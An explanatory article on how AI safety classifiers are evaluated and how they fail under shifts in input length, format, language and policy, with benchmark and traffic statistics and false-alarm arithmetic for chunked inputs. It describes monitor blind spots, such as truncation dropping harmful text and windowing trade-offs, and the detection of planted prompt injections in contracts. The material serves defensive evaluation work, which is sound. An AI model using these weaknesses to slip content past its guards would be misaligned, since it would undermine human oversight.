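# Testing safety classifiers on inputs of different length, format and language

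## What a safety classifier does and what it means for its inputs to shift

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a program that labels text entering or leaving an AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use guards to supplement the safety training of the main model, the large language model that answers the user. Many guards are also language models, usually much smaller than the main model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, further trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for this task and released it. Much of the later work follows their design.

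Developers test guards mostly on short, single messages whose correct labels they already know. In real use, the same guard may receive a long contract, a conversation of fifty turns, a shell command or a message in Swahili. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in training and testing and the inputs received in real use. It matters here because a guard's error rates can rise without any visible sign. Detecting the rise requires checking the guard's verdicts against correct labels, which are rarely available for live traffic.

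### Where the guard sits

A guard can check the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, or check the model's response. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants provide them. Most response guards classify the answer only once it is complete, but Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version that labels each fragment of text as the main model produces it, so the system can stop an answer before it is finished.

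AI agents act by issuing tool calls, which are short structured instructions such as a request to book a room or delete a file. A guard can also check these calls, approving or blocking each one before it runs. The guards that *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested on this task mostly receive the user's request, the history so far, the proposed action and a list of the available tools.

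Deployed safety classifiers may read more than the latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers run on every request to Fable models and cover whatever the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block.

### One request, from text to verdict

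In an example from Llama Guard's paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. Before the main model receives the question, software pastes it into a template with four parts: an instruction that states whose messages to assess, the policy (a numbered list of forbidden categories, with descriptions), the conversation, and the required output format.

The guard reads the filled template as tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its window, the most text it can read at once, must hold both the policy text and the message. Meta trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens. If an input is longer than the window, the system must either drop some of the text or use chunking, which means splitting the text into pieces that fit and combining the verdicts.

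At the end of the template, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) subtracts the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe" and calls the result the margin, m. The guard's score is the probability of "unsafe" when all other tokens are ignored, which is 1/(1 + e^−m). A margin of zero therefore gives a score of one half.

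The threshold turns the score into a decision. A system that picks the more likely of the two words is using a threshold of 0.5, whether or not anyone chose that value. An operator who wants fewer false alarms could raise the threshold to 0.9, which requires a margin of about 2.2. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) allows a different threshold and list of forbidden categories for each request.

The guard judges the tiger question safe, and the main model answers it. Suppose the answer advises the user to steal a tiger from a zoo. The software fills the template again with the instruction to assess the assistant, and the guard returns "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning. The operator decides what happens next, and usually withholds the answer. On the Fable models, Anthropic instead sends many blocked requests to a less capable model and tells the user about the switch.

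A classifier sometimes returns no usable verdict. Some models write hidden reasoning first, and a tight limit on output length can cut them off before they answer. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gave three such models a limit of 16 tokens and got no valid score from any of them in 100 attempts each. The danger is that the surrounding software may convert an empty output into a default score, which looks to the operator like an ordinary judgement.

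### Encoders, fine-tuned guards and general models

Llama Guard belongs to the middle of three families of classifier, ordered by size. The smallest are encoders, which read the whole input at once and score each label without generating text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Its average F1 (an accuracy measure, defined below) on prompt benchmarks was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best larger guard tested, and it processed up to 16 times as many inputs in the same time. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) lists several encoders with narrower jobs, including PromptGuard 2, which detects only attempts to override a model's instructions.

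Fine-tuned guards such as Llama Guard start as general language models and learn the task from labelled examples. Their template contains a written policy, but replacing it only partly adapts them to new rules. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules, Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original policy in the template, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with a few examples added. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that a Llama guard given the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky often passed targeted insults that the policy explicitly classed as rude, while Llama 4, a general model from the same family, flagged them.

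The remaining family consists of general models that take a written policy as input and apply it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models trained to do this with any policy a developer writes. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. The more flexible approach takes more computing power, and OpenAI says that this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of all the computation in some of its launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers, set to miss little, and sends only what they flag to the slower model.

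Guards that are larger or that reason before answering are not reliably better. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained a small encoder and a reasoning guard on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na cautions that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. If so, these results are weak evidence of how guards compare on long or oddly formatted inputs, which may require more reasoning.

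### Counting the errors

A guard can pass something unsafe or flag something safe, and the standard measures combine these two errors in different ways. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts. The table shows its results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard as percentages of all texts (they add up to 100.1 because of rounding).

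| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 46.0 | 8.8 |
| Truly safe | 20.9 | 24.4 |

Unsafe recall is the share of truly unsafe inputs that the guard flags, 46.0 out of 54.8, or 84%. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe inputs that it flags, 20.9 out of 45.3, or 46%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly unsafe, 46.0 out of 66.9, or 69%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.76. It does not include the 24.4 in the bottom right corner, which represents safe inputs that the guard correctly leaves unflagged.

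A false positive rate of 46% would make a chatbot unusable, but two features of the test help explain it. First, all the safe texts came from a collection of web snippets sorted by an automatic toxicity score, and many were borderline. Second, Harsh and colleagues counted the Qwen guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. When they counted it as safe on the same texts, recall fell from 84% to 47% and precision rose from 69% to 89%, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. Recall therefore means little without the false positive rate.

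AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a guard that scores at random and 1 for a guard that separates safe and unsafe inputs perfectly. Joining the Qwen guard's two operating points to the corners of the plot gives an AUROC of about 0.77.

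AUROC can miss the effects of a shift in inputs because it depends only on how the classifier ranks them. If a change of format raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but a guard with a fixed threshold would flag more safe text. This problem shows up only in error rates measured at the threshold in use.

Recall and the false positive rate also have the advantage of not depending on the share of test inputs that are unsafe, because recall is calculated only from unsafe inputs and the false positive rate only from safe ones. Precision and F1 do depend on that share. When unsafe inputs are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low.

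### Inputs, prevalence and policy

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is an input and Y is its correct label. This distribution describes how often each input occurs together with each label. The definition covers several different kinds of change, which call for different remedies.

In the first case, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but the rule for labelling them, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, an agent that used to book a hotel through a structured JSON record might now write a shell command that makes the same booking. Both actions are harmless, so if the guard's verdict changes, at least one verdict is wrong. Input shift is the easiest kind to test because an experimenter can write the same content in two ways and compare the verdicts.

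Prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y), the share of inputs that are truly unsafe, while the distribution of inputs within the safe and unsafe classes stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, during which the same symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease. For guards, the share of unsafe inputs usually falls instead. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, 55% of the texts are unsafe, and a homework helper for schools will receive a far smaller share. If only the mix has changed, recall and the false positive rate should stay the same, but precision will fall, and a threshold that suited the benchmark may work badly for the school.

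Policy shift, which statisticians call concept shift, changes the rule that labels the inputs, so P(Y|X) changes while the inputs stay the same. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. Under the most permissive policy none of them was unsafe, and under the strictest 59% were, including a picture of a couple embracing. Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity level at which a text counts as unsafe from 0.3 to 0.7, which reduced the unsafe share of the benchmark from 90.6% to 24.5%. The Qwen guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, although its verdicts had not changed.

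Public benchmarks apply different policies on what counts as unsafe. Qwen Team ran its 8-billion-parameter guard in a strict mode, which counts controversial inputs as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the guard had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it had 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A guard may therefore do worse on a new test set only because the labels follow a different policy.

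Companies also change their policies while a system is running. OpenAI says it often launches a model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the real risks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier to allow for harmless uses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a little later that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from new rules and how much from a more accurate classifier.

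In practice, different kinds of shift often occur together. Leong tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a guard's scores drift, on streams that switched from benign to mostly harmful prompts. Leong points out that the alarm responds to changes in the mix of safe and unsafe prompts as well as in their wording. It can't show that the guard has become less accurate.

Changes of length and format count as input shift only if the added or rewritten text leaves the correct label unchanged. Added text can easily change it. For example, a question about lethal doses of a sedative may need a different label when it appears below a hospital's overdose protocol than when it appears alone. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they placed short unsafe passages in long safe text. They took the filler from Wikipedia and discarded every piece that any of a set of guards had flagged.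 The filter checked each piece by itself, so it could not rule out filler that changes the meaning of the passage beside it. This risk seems small when encyclopedia text surrounds a plainly harmful request, but it would be larger with fiction, news reports or medical records, which can supply a harmless reason for the same words.

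## What guard benchmarks contain and what deployed systems receive

Published scores for guards draw heavily on seven public test sets: ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, BeaverTails, WildGuardTest, Aegis 2.0, XSTest and HarmBench. The sizes in the table come from researchers who reused the test sets. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced with NVIDIA, covers ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and XSTest. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,679 items from OpenAI Moderation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) scored guards on the test portion of Aegis 2.0. Harsh and colleagues started from the BeaverTails and HarmBench totals shown in the table.

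| Test set | Content | Items | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts that people typed into a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot | about 5,100 | about 7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Single texts that OpenAI labelled under its own rules | 1,679 | mixed |
| BeaverTails | Questions with answers, with human labels for 14 kinds of harm | 27,186 | mixed |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts and responses, some synthetic and some human-written | about 1,725 | mixed |
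| Aegis 2.0 | Requests and responses from an NVIDIA collection | 1,964 requests, 813 responses | mixed |
| XSTest | Handwritten prompts | 450 | 44% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for testing whether models resist them | 400 | 100% |

ToxicChat comes closest to live traffic, which helps explain its low share of toxic prompts. But its prompts come from visitors to a free chatbot demo in 2023, who probably tested the chatbot's limits more often than users of an office assistant would.

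XSTest has the narrower purpose of exposing false alarms triggered by particular words. Its 250 safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. A guard that reacts to vocabulary will flag many of them. The set contains nothing resembling a contract or a log file.

HarmBench has no safe items, so it can measure recall but not the false positive rate. Its items are also so easy that good guards score about the same. Harsh and colleagues kept 103 of them in their benchmark, and the five guards with the highest overall recall each caught at least 99%. The same five guards caught between 62% and 80% of the unsafe texts from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of web snippets that supplied most of the benchmark.

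Most of this material is in English. Harsh and colleagues tested only in English. Oblakov and colleagues, who built a guard for Russian and English, write that published guards are trained and evaluated mainly on English.

### How newer collections reuse the same sets

Newer benchmarks are larger, but much of their text comes from earlier datasets. Mo and colleagues assembled GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 items from nine sources. Aegis 2.0 contributes the most, with 9,219 items, followed by WildGuardMix, the collection to which WildGuardTest belongs, with 6,939. ToxicChat supplies 4,984, BeaverTails 4,425 and OpenAI Moderation 1,679. These five sources make up 84% of GuardZoo.

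The rest of GuardZoo includes 2,650 items from S-Eval, another set of safety prompts, and 2,564 from three collections of agent behaviour, PolicyGuardBench, ASSE-Bench and R-Judge. GuardZoo therefore includes multi-turn conversations and records of agents at work, but the three agent collections make up only 8% of the total, so a guard could fail on every agent record and still have good overall accuracy.

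Mo and colleagues relabelled all the items under a common list of 15 harms. Three commercial language models first labelled each item independently. When all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, their label was kept, which happened for 20,133 items. People decided the labels for the other 12,327. GuardZoo is thus "human-annotated" mainly where the models disagreed. If all three models mislabel an unusual item in the same way, the wrong label stays in the benchmark, and a guard that classifies the item correctly is marked wrong.

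Oblakov and colleagues assembled a wider suite of 44 datasets in 19 groups and ran 35 guards on it. The suite includes six of the seven familiar sets, all except WildGuardTest. The datasets are less varied than their number suggests, because some are slices or translations of one another. For example, the multilingual benchmark PolyGuard counts as four datasets, and the English and Russian tests of prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions) are translations of the same 4,417 items.

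Seven of the 19 groups contain no safe items, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. Each example in the suite is a single turn with no conversation history. For the response tests, Oblakov and colleagues gave each guard the assistant's reply without the request that prompted it. This makes the guards easier to compare, but it removes information that a deployed response guard would normally have.

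Heavy reuse creates another problem because the same collections also serve as training data. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompt set overlapped with their own guard's training data. They also flagged an NVIDIA guard trained partly on data from Aegis 2.0. When they removed the overlapping items and scored their guard again, no result changed by more than about 0.02, so memorizing those items contributed little to its performance. Even without the duplicates, though, a guard trained on other items from the same collections is still tested on familiar lengths, styles and topics.

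Artificial Analysis used only three of the sets: 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. It scored no responses, and if a guard's template had a slot for the assistant's answer, it left the slot empty. It made a more careful comparison by publishing the instructions given to each model, measuring speed, and reporting the share of unsafe content caught separately from the share of safe content allowed. Its headline number is less informative because it averages the F1 scores of the three sets with equal weight, so the 450 handwritten XSTest prompts count as much as the 5,083 prompts from real users. Artificial Analysis says that future benchmarks should cover multi-turn conversations and tool calls.

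Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) created new test items for *POLY-GUARD* instead of collecting existing ones. (The dataset is separate from the multilingual PolyGuard.) They extracted over 1,000 specific rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight areas: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, and a further step produced a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The dataset contains more than 100,000 statements, questions, instructions and conversations.

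F1 scores varied widely by subject. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 81.6 on cybersecurity and 13.8 on code generation. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored about 20 on social media messages and zero on finance. Some of this variation is policy shift, since a commercial filter for hate and violence was never meant to enforce rules on insider trading. But a company that uses such a filter with a financial assistant will still get the lower performance.

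Kang and colleagues also found that guards did better on conversations than on single requests. In these generated dialogues the user's intention emerges gradually, so several turns may carry evidence of it, whereas a real conversation can contain one harmful message among fifty ordinary ones. The result therefore does not show that long conversations are easy for guards.

### How long the test items are

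Input length is harder to establish than a benchmark's size or subject. Artificial Analysis gives no token counts for its 7,232 prompts, although it used prompt length to choose the sample for its speed test. The evidence about the other collections is indirect, but all of it suggests that their texts are short.

Oblakov and colleagues report that only 1% of their training texts were longer than about 805 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, before adding the guard's own instructions. This figure describes training data, but the texts come largely from the same kinds of moderation datasets as test items.

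ToxicChat's prompts are probably similar in length to those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a much larger collection of chatbot conversations, because the two come from similar settings. The research group LMSYS released both. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) drew about 900 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to test computing costs, and they averaged 58 tokens.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined a guard that classifies a prompt by comparing it with 100 stored examples. The study sorted Aegis 2.0 prompts into three groups: up to 256 tokens, 257 to 1,000, and over 1,000. The two shorter groups came from the official test and validation portions. The longest group also included prompts from the training portion that were not among the stored examples, probably because the official test data held too few long prompts to fill a group of 250 to 300. Including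 long prompts mattered because the guard ranked them much less accurately than short ones.

Failing on long inputs would barely lower a guard's overall score on Aegis 2.0. If 1% of the unsafe items in a test set were long and a guard missed all of them, its recall would fall by at most one percentage point. Differences between guards are often larger than that, so a developer comparing overall scores would have no reason to suspect a problem with length.

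### How long real inputs are

Most measurements of real use come from engineers who study how to run language models cheaply. They count tokens because tokens determine cost, and they don't study safety. The table compares their figures with the little that is known about test and training data for guards.

| Text | Source | Input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts for one guard | Oblakov and colleagues | 99th percentile about 805 |
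| Prompts in a three-set guard benchmark | Artificial Analysis | no figures published |
| Chatbot prompts, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Feng and colleagues | mean 58 |
| Chatbot prompts, WildChat-1M | Feng and colleagues | mean 154 |
| First messages in ShareGPT conversations | Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* | mean 267, 99th percentile 3,264 |
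| Scientific articles for summarizing | Schwethelm and colleagues | mean 6,989, median 6,436 |
| All text requests to one commercial platform over a year | Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving* | mean about 5,850, range roughly 100 to 100,000 |
| Single steps of coding agents | Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab* | median about 119,000 of earlier text and 875 of new text |

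Models split text into tokens differently, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the large ones are clear. The median coding-agent step involves about 450 times as much text as the mean ShareGPT message.

The chat figures are close to those of the benchmarks. ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and most of its opening messages would fit easily in the 4,096-token window of the original Llama Guard. But Schwethelm and colleagues used only the first exchange of each conversation, which excludes later history, and dropped any exchange longer than 16,384 tokens in total. Both choices lower the figures. By contrast, more than half of the scientific articles in their summarizing task were longer than Llama Guard's entire window, before counting the policy text that has to share it.

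Requests from software are longer still. Nixon and colleagues studied 6.12 billion requests made from April 2025 to April 2026 to a platform that runs mostly open models for other companies and developers. The requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens, or about 5,850 each. The median was also in the thousands, so the high average is not due only to a few enormous requests. The paper's introduction describes a shift towards longer inputs, but its monthly figures show input lengths staying broadly stable. A separate breakdown by join date shows that newer users tend to send longer prompts.

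Coding agents are the extreme case. Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. At each step, the model reads everything so far, issues a command and receives the result. The result stays in the context, so the input grows until the system has to summarize it. At the median step, the model reads about 119,000 tokens of earlier material and 875 new ones, and writes 214 in reply.

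Response guards receive a similar range of lengths. In four collections of ordinary chat, Feng and colleagues found median answers of 120 to 292 tokens, and 99% of answers were under 2,500. In four collections of output from reasoning models, medians ranged from 1,838 to 5,516 tokens and 99th percentiles from about 16,000 to 22,000. In two of these collections, more than half of the outputs would not fit in a 4,096-token window if the guard had to read the reasoning as well as the answer.

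### Why an average is a poor guide

The mean length of a set of requests can be far from the length of any one of them. If 95 of 100 requests contain 1,000 tokens each and the other five contain 100,000 each, the mean is 5,950 tokens, close to the figure for the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied. Testing a classifier only at 6,000 tokens would leave both of the actual lengths untested.

In the same example, a guard with a window of 4,096 tokens could read 95% of the requests in full, but the five long requests contain 84% of all the text. If harmful passages can appear anywhere in retrieved documents and tool results, the share of text the guard can read is at least as relevant as the share of requests it can read in full.

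Real data is skewed in the same way. In the coding sessions, the mean number of user requests was 9.2, the median was one, and the busiest 1% had 137 or more. A benchmark built around the average session would include few single quick tasks or week-long projects. Test designers need percentiles, and ideally the full distribution, to decide how many items to include at each length.

### Whom the traffic figures represent

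Each source also has its own bias. ShareGPT over-represents conversations that someone thought worth publishing, and it dates from an early period of chatbot use. Researchers kept using it partly because better data was scarce. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *FineServe* that engineers have often combined ShareGPT with artificial arrival times as a substitute for real traffic.

The platform data of Nixon and colleagues counts every request equally, so a program that sends a million requests has a million times the influence of a person who sends one. Automation seems to be common, because when the same user called the same model again, about half of the calls came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, which is faster than anyone can type. A company whose customers write their own messages will probably receive shorter inputs than those in this data.

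Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Its users pick a model for each request, which makes them more technical and price-conscious than typical chatbot users. Coding assistance and creative role-play were especially popular. The seven familiar test sets contain little of either, and the shortage of role-play is a particular problem because fiction often contains violence or threats that a guard has to interpret in context.

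TraceLab has the most detailed data but the narrowest sample. The 43 developers recorded their own work, much of it research on computer systems, and both agents were designed for long sessions. The figures are good evidence that inputs above 100,000 tokens are routine for coding agents, but weak evidence about agents that book travel or answer customers' emails.

To protect privacy, the large traces contain counts and timestamps but not the text. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to prompts or answers, and their topic labels came from a program that read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample. Zhu and colleagues removed the messages and tool results from the data they released. Outsiders can therefore find out how long inputs are, but not how many are in Swahili, contain a table or are unsafe. Only an operator with access to its own logs can measure its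 deployment mix, the share of real traffic in each combination of length, format and language.

### What the guard has to read

The TraceLab sessions show some differences in form even without their text. A user message started only about 11% of the steps, and a tool result started the rest. Three tools accounted for more than 80% of each agent's calls. For Claude Code, these tools run shell commands, read files and edit files. A guard monitoring such an agent would mostly receive commands, source code and program output, whereas the benchmarks consist mostly of sentences that a person addressed to an assistant, or of the assistant's reply.

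Zhang and colleagues expect similar differences between other kinds of work. They say coding requests are more likely to follow a template, return structured output and carry over a long context, while chat and role-play often run over many turns. So two requests with the same number of tokens can pose quite different problems for a classifier.

The traffic figures describe what the main model reads, but a guard need not read all of it. At the median coding step, the 875 new tokens would fit in a 4,096-token window with room for the policy. The full context of about 120,000 tokens would need 30 such windows even without the policy. On Anthropic's Fable models, the classifiers cover everything the model reads. If an operator checks only the newest text, the inputs are much closer in length to those in the benchmarks, but the guard lacks the earlier messages that may explain why a command is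 harmless or dangerous.

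## Inputs longer than the classifier can read: truncation, chunking and false alarms

Many guards have context windows too small for ordinary documents. Meta's page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, an encoder that detects prompt injection, lists a limit of 512 tokens. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes two prompt guards trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. Longer inputs must be cut to fit (truncation) or split into pieces (chunking).

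### Cutting the input off

Truncation usually keeps the beginning of a text and discards the rest. The classifier then returns a verdict on the part it received, and nothing in the output shows that the text was cut. Keeping the end instead loses earlier context that may explain the latest message.

The harm from truncation depends on where the important text is. Ronchetti found one harmful case and one fairly harmless case in the audit of kNNGuard, the guard that compares a prompt with 100 stored examples. One part of the guard, a sentence encoder, ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. The harmful case was HaluBench, which tests whether a passage supports an answer. Each input contains the passage, then a question, then the answer. In every input longer than 1,000 tokens, the limit cut off the question and the answer, so the encoder had no answer to check against the passage. The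 same happened in 61% to 66% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

Truncation did little harm on the long prompts from Aegis 2.0. The harmful topic usually ran through the whole prompt, so the first 256 tokens were about as informative as the middle or the end. A developer who tested only on such prompts could wrongly conclude that truncation is safe.

The encoder's results on HaluBench stayed close to chance even when it read the whole text. Ronchetti attributes this to the encoder representing the general meaning of a text, which is too coarse for finding a contradiction between an answer and a passage.

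### Reading the input in windows

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a sliding window for long inputs. The guard classifies the first window of W tokens, moves forward by S tokens (the stride), and repeats this until it reaches the end. If it judges any window unsafe, the system flags the whole input.

When the stride equals the window length, the guard reads every token once, but a boundary can split a harmful sentence so that neither half looks harmful. Overlapping windows reduce this risk. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, any passage of up to 512 tokens appears whole in at least one window.

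Overlapping windows require more computation. With a window of W tokens and a stride of S, an input of L tokens needs 1 + (L − W)/S windows, rounding the fraction up. In the report's example, a 10,000-token input with a window of 4,096 and a stride of 2,048 takes four passes. Without overlap it would take three, and truncation would take one. But a 4,096-token window is more than three times as long as anything in the guard's training data. An operator who kept to 1,200-token windows with a stride of 600 would need 16 passes for the same input.

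Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, also note that chunking lets a guard handle text of any length but makes it slower and reduces how many requests it can process. Meta recommends scanning the segments in parallel, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. Because of the delay, *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes the sliding window mainly for checks that run in the background, while a faster guard reads a single window before the main model answers. The main model may therefore answer a harmful request before the background check finds it.

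### How false alarms add up

Flagging an input when any window looks unsafe also increases false alarms. Suppose a guard wrongly flags a clean window with probability f. It passes that window with probability 1 − f. If errors in different windows are independent, it passes all n windows of a clean document with probability (1 − f)^n. The false positive rate for the document is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

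With f = 1% and 40 windows, the guard passes a clean document with probability 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so it wrongly flags about 33% of clean documents. A coding agent's median context of about 120,000 tokens would fill 235 windows of 512 tokens, which would raise the rate to 91%. The rate rises because a longer document gives the guard more chances to make a mistake, even though its accuracy on each window stays the same.

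Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured this effect with a small detector of instructions planted in documents. It scores 15-word windows, starting a new one every five words, and uses the highest window score as the document's score. They ran it on 500 clean slices of email text at each of seven lengths, always with a threshold of 0.5. The last column of the table applies the formula to the false-alarm rate of about 3.3% per window implied by the shortest slices.

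| Words in clean text | Windows | Measured false positive rate | Rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% (starting point) |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 80% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The detector flagged every clean text of 2,000 words because its threshold, which suited short texts, was far too low for long ones. It still scored nearly all texts with planted instructions higher than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.998 at that length.

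To keep the false alarm rate for documents at a, the rate per window, f, must be 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n). For a document rate of 1% over 40 windows, f is 0.025%, or one false alarm in about 4,000 clean windows. For this reason, Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend thresholds that depend on length. The drawback is that the same harmful passage needs a higher score to be flagged in a long document than in a short one.

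### Why errors in one document are related

At the middle lengths in the table, the measured rates are well below the formula's predictions. The predictions are rough because only 32 of the 500 shortest texts were flagged, but a gap is expected. Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so a phrase that causes a false alarm in one window will often cause another in the next.

A classifier can also make the same error on windows that don't overlap, because a document tends to keep the same style and format throughout. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that the guard PIGuard had a false positive rate of 24.6% on README files, the introductory documents of software projects. Stripping out the files' markup lowered the rate to 5.6%. A file with tables and badges in one window is likely to have more of them in others.

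Suppose 2% of documents have a format that makes a guard flag half of their windows, and the guard flags no windows in other documents. Its average false positive rate per window is 1%, as in the earlier example. With 40 windows per document, it will flag almost all of the oddly formatted documents and none of the rest, so the document rate is about 2% instead of 33%. The false positive rate for single windows therefore doesn't determine the rate for documents, and the operator has to run whole clean documents through the system to measure it. When errors are related, fewer documents are wrongly flagged, but more of them come from the same users, who may find that almost everything they submit is blocked.

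The kind of text can also change the false alarm rate per window. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of clean Enron emails, which typically filled 38 windows. The same threshold flagged 46% of clean Wikipedia articles, which typically filled 193 windows, and 84% of government reports, which typically filled 1,335. When they cut all texts to 100 words and reset the threshold for that length, the rates were between 3.6% and 8.5%. They conclude that the difference came from the number of windows, not the subject. Length probably explains most of it, but a collection of web pages is a partial exception. The detector flagged 17.7% of these pages and 5.8% of the emails, although a typical page filled only 40 windows. A minority of very long pages could account for this, or the pages may contain more text that resembles an instruction.

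### Eleven guards on legal contracts

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) has the largest set of figures on real long documents. All three work at Ivo AI, a contract-review company. They tested guards that detect prompt injection, a risk in contract review because the other party writes much of the text the AI system reads. The guards are all small encoders, so the rates don't carry over to larger guards such as Llama Guard.

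The clean documents were 683 confidential commercial contracts from a contract-review service and 510 contracts from CUAD, a public collection of company filings. The median contract in each set had about 6,400 tokens. Heimann and colleagues split each contract into separate 512-token windows for nine of the guards. For the guards from Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender, they used 2,048-token windows, as the vendors advised. A contract counted as flagged if any window scored above the vendor's default threshold of 0.5.

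| Detector | False positive rate, 683 proprietary contracts | False positive rate, 510 CUAD contracts |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT guard | 92.39% | 100% |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100% |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.02% | 0.20% |
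| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% | 0% |
| Five text patterns | 0.29% | 0% |

Four of the guards would flag too many ordinary contracts for a company to use them to block documents. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but it missed almost every instruction the researchers planted in contracts. The five text patterns, which are regular expressions that match stock phrases from known attacks, caught only 22% of the planted instructions, yet no guard did better on both detection and false alarms.

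A false positive rate that would look excellent on a benchmark of short texts can cause many of these errors when a document fills many windows. The median contract filled 13 windows of 512 tokens. If errors were independent across windows, PIGuard would need to flag only about 0.7% of clean windows to flag 8.64% of contracts of that length.

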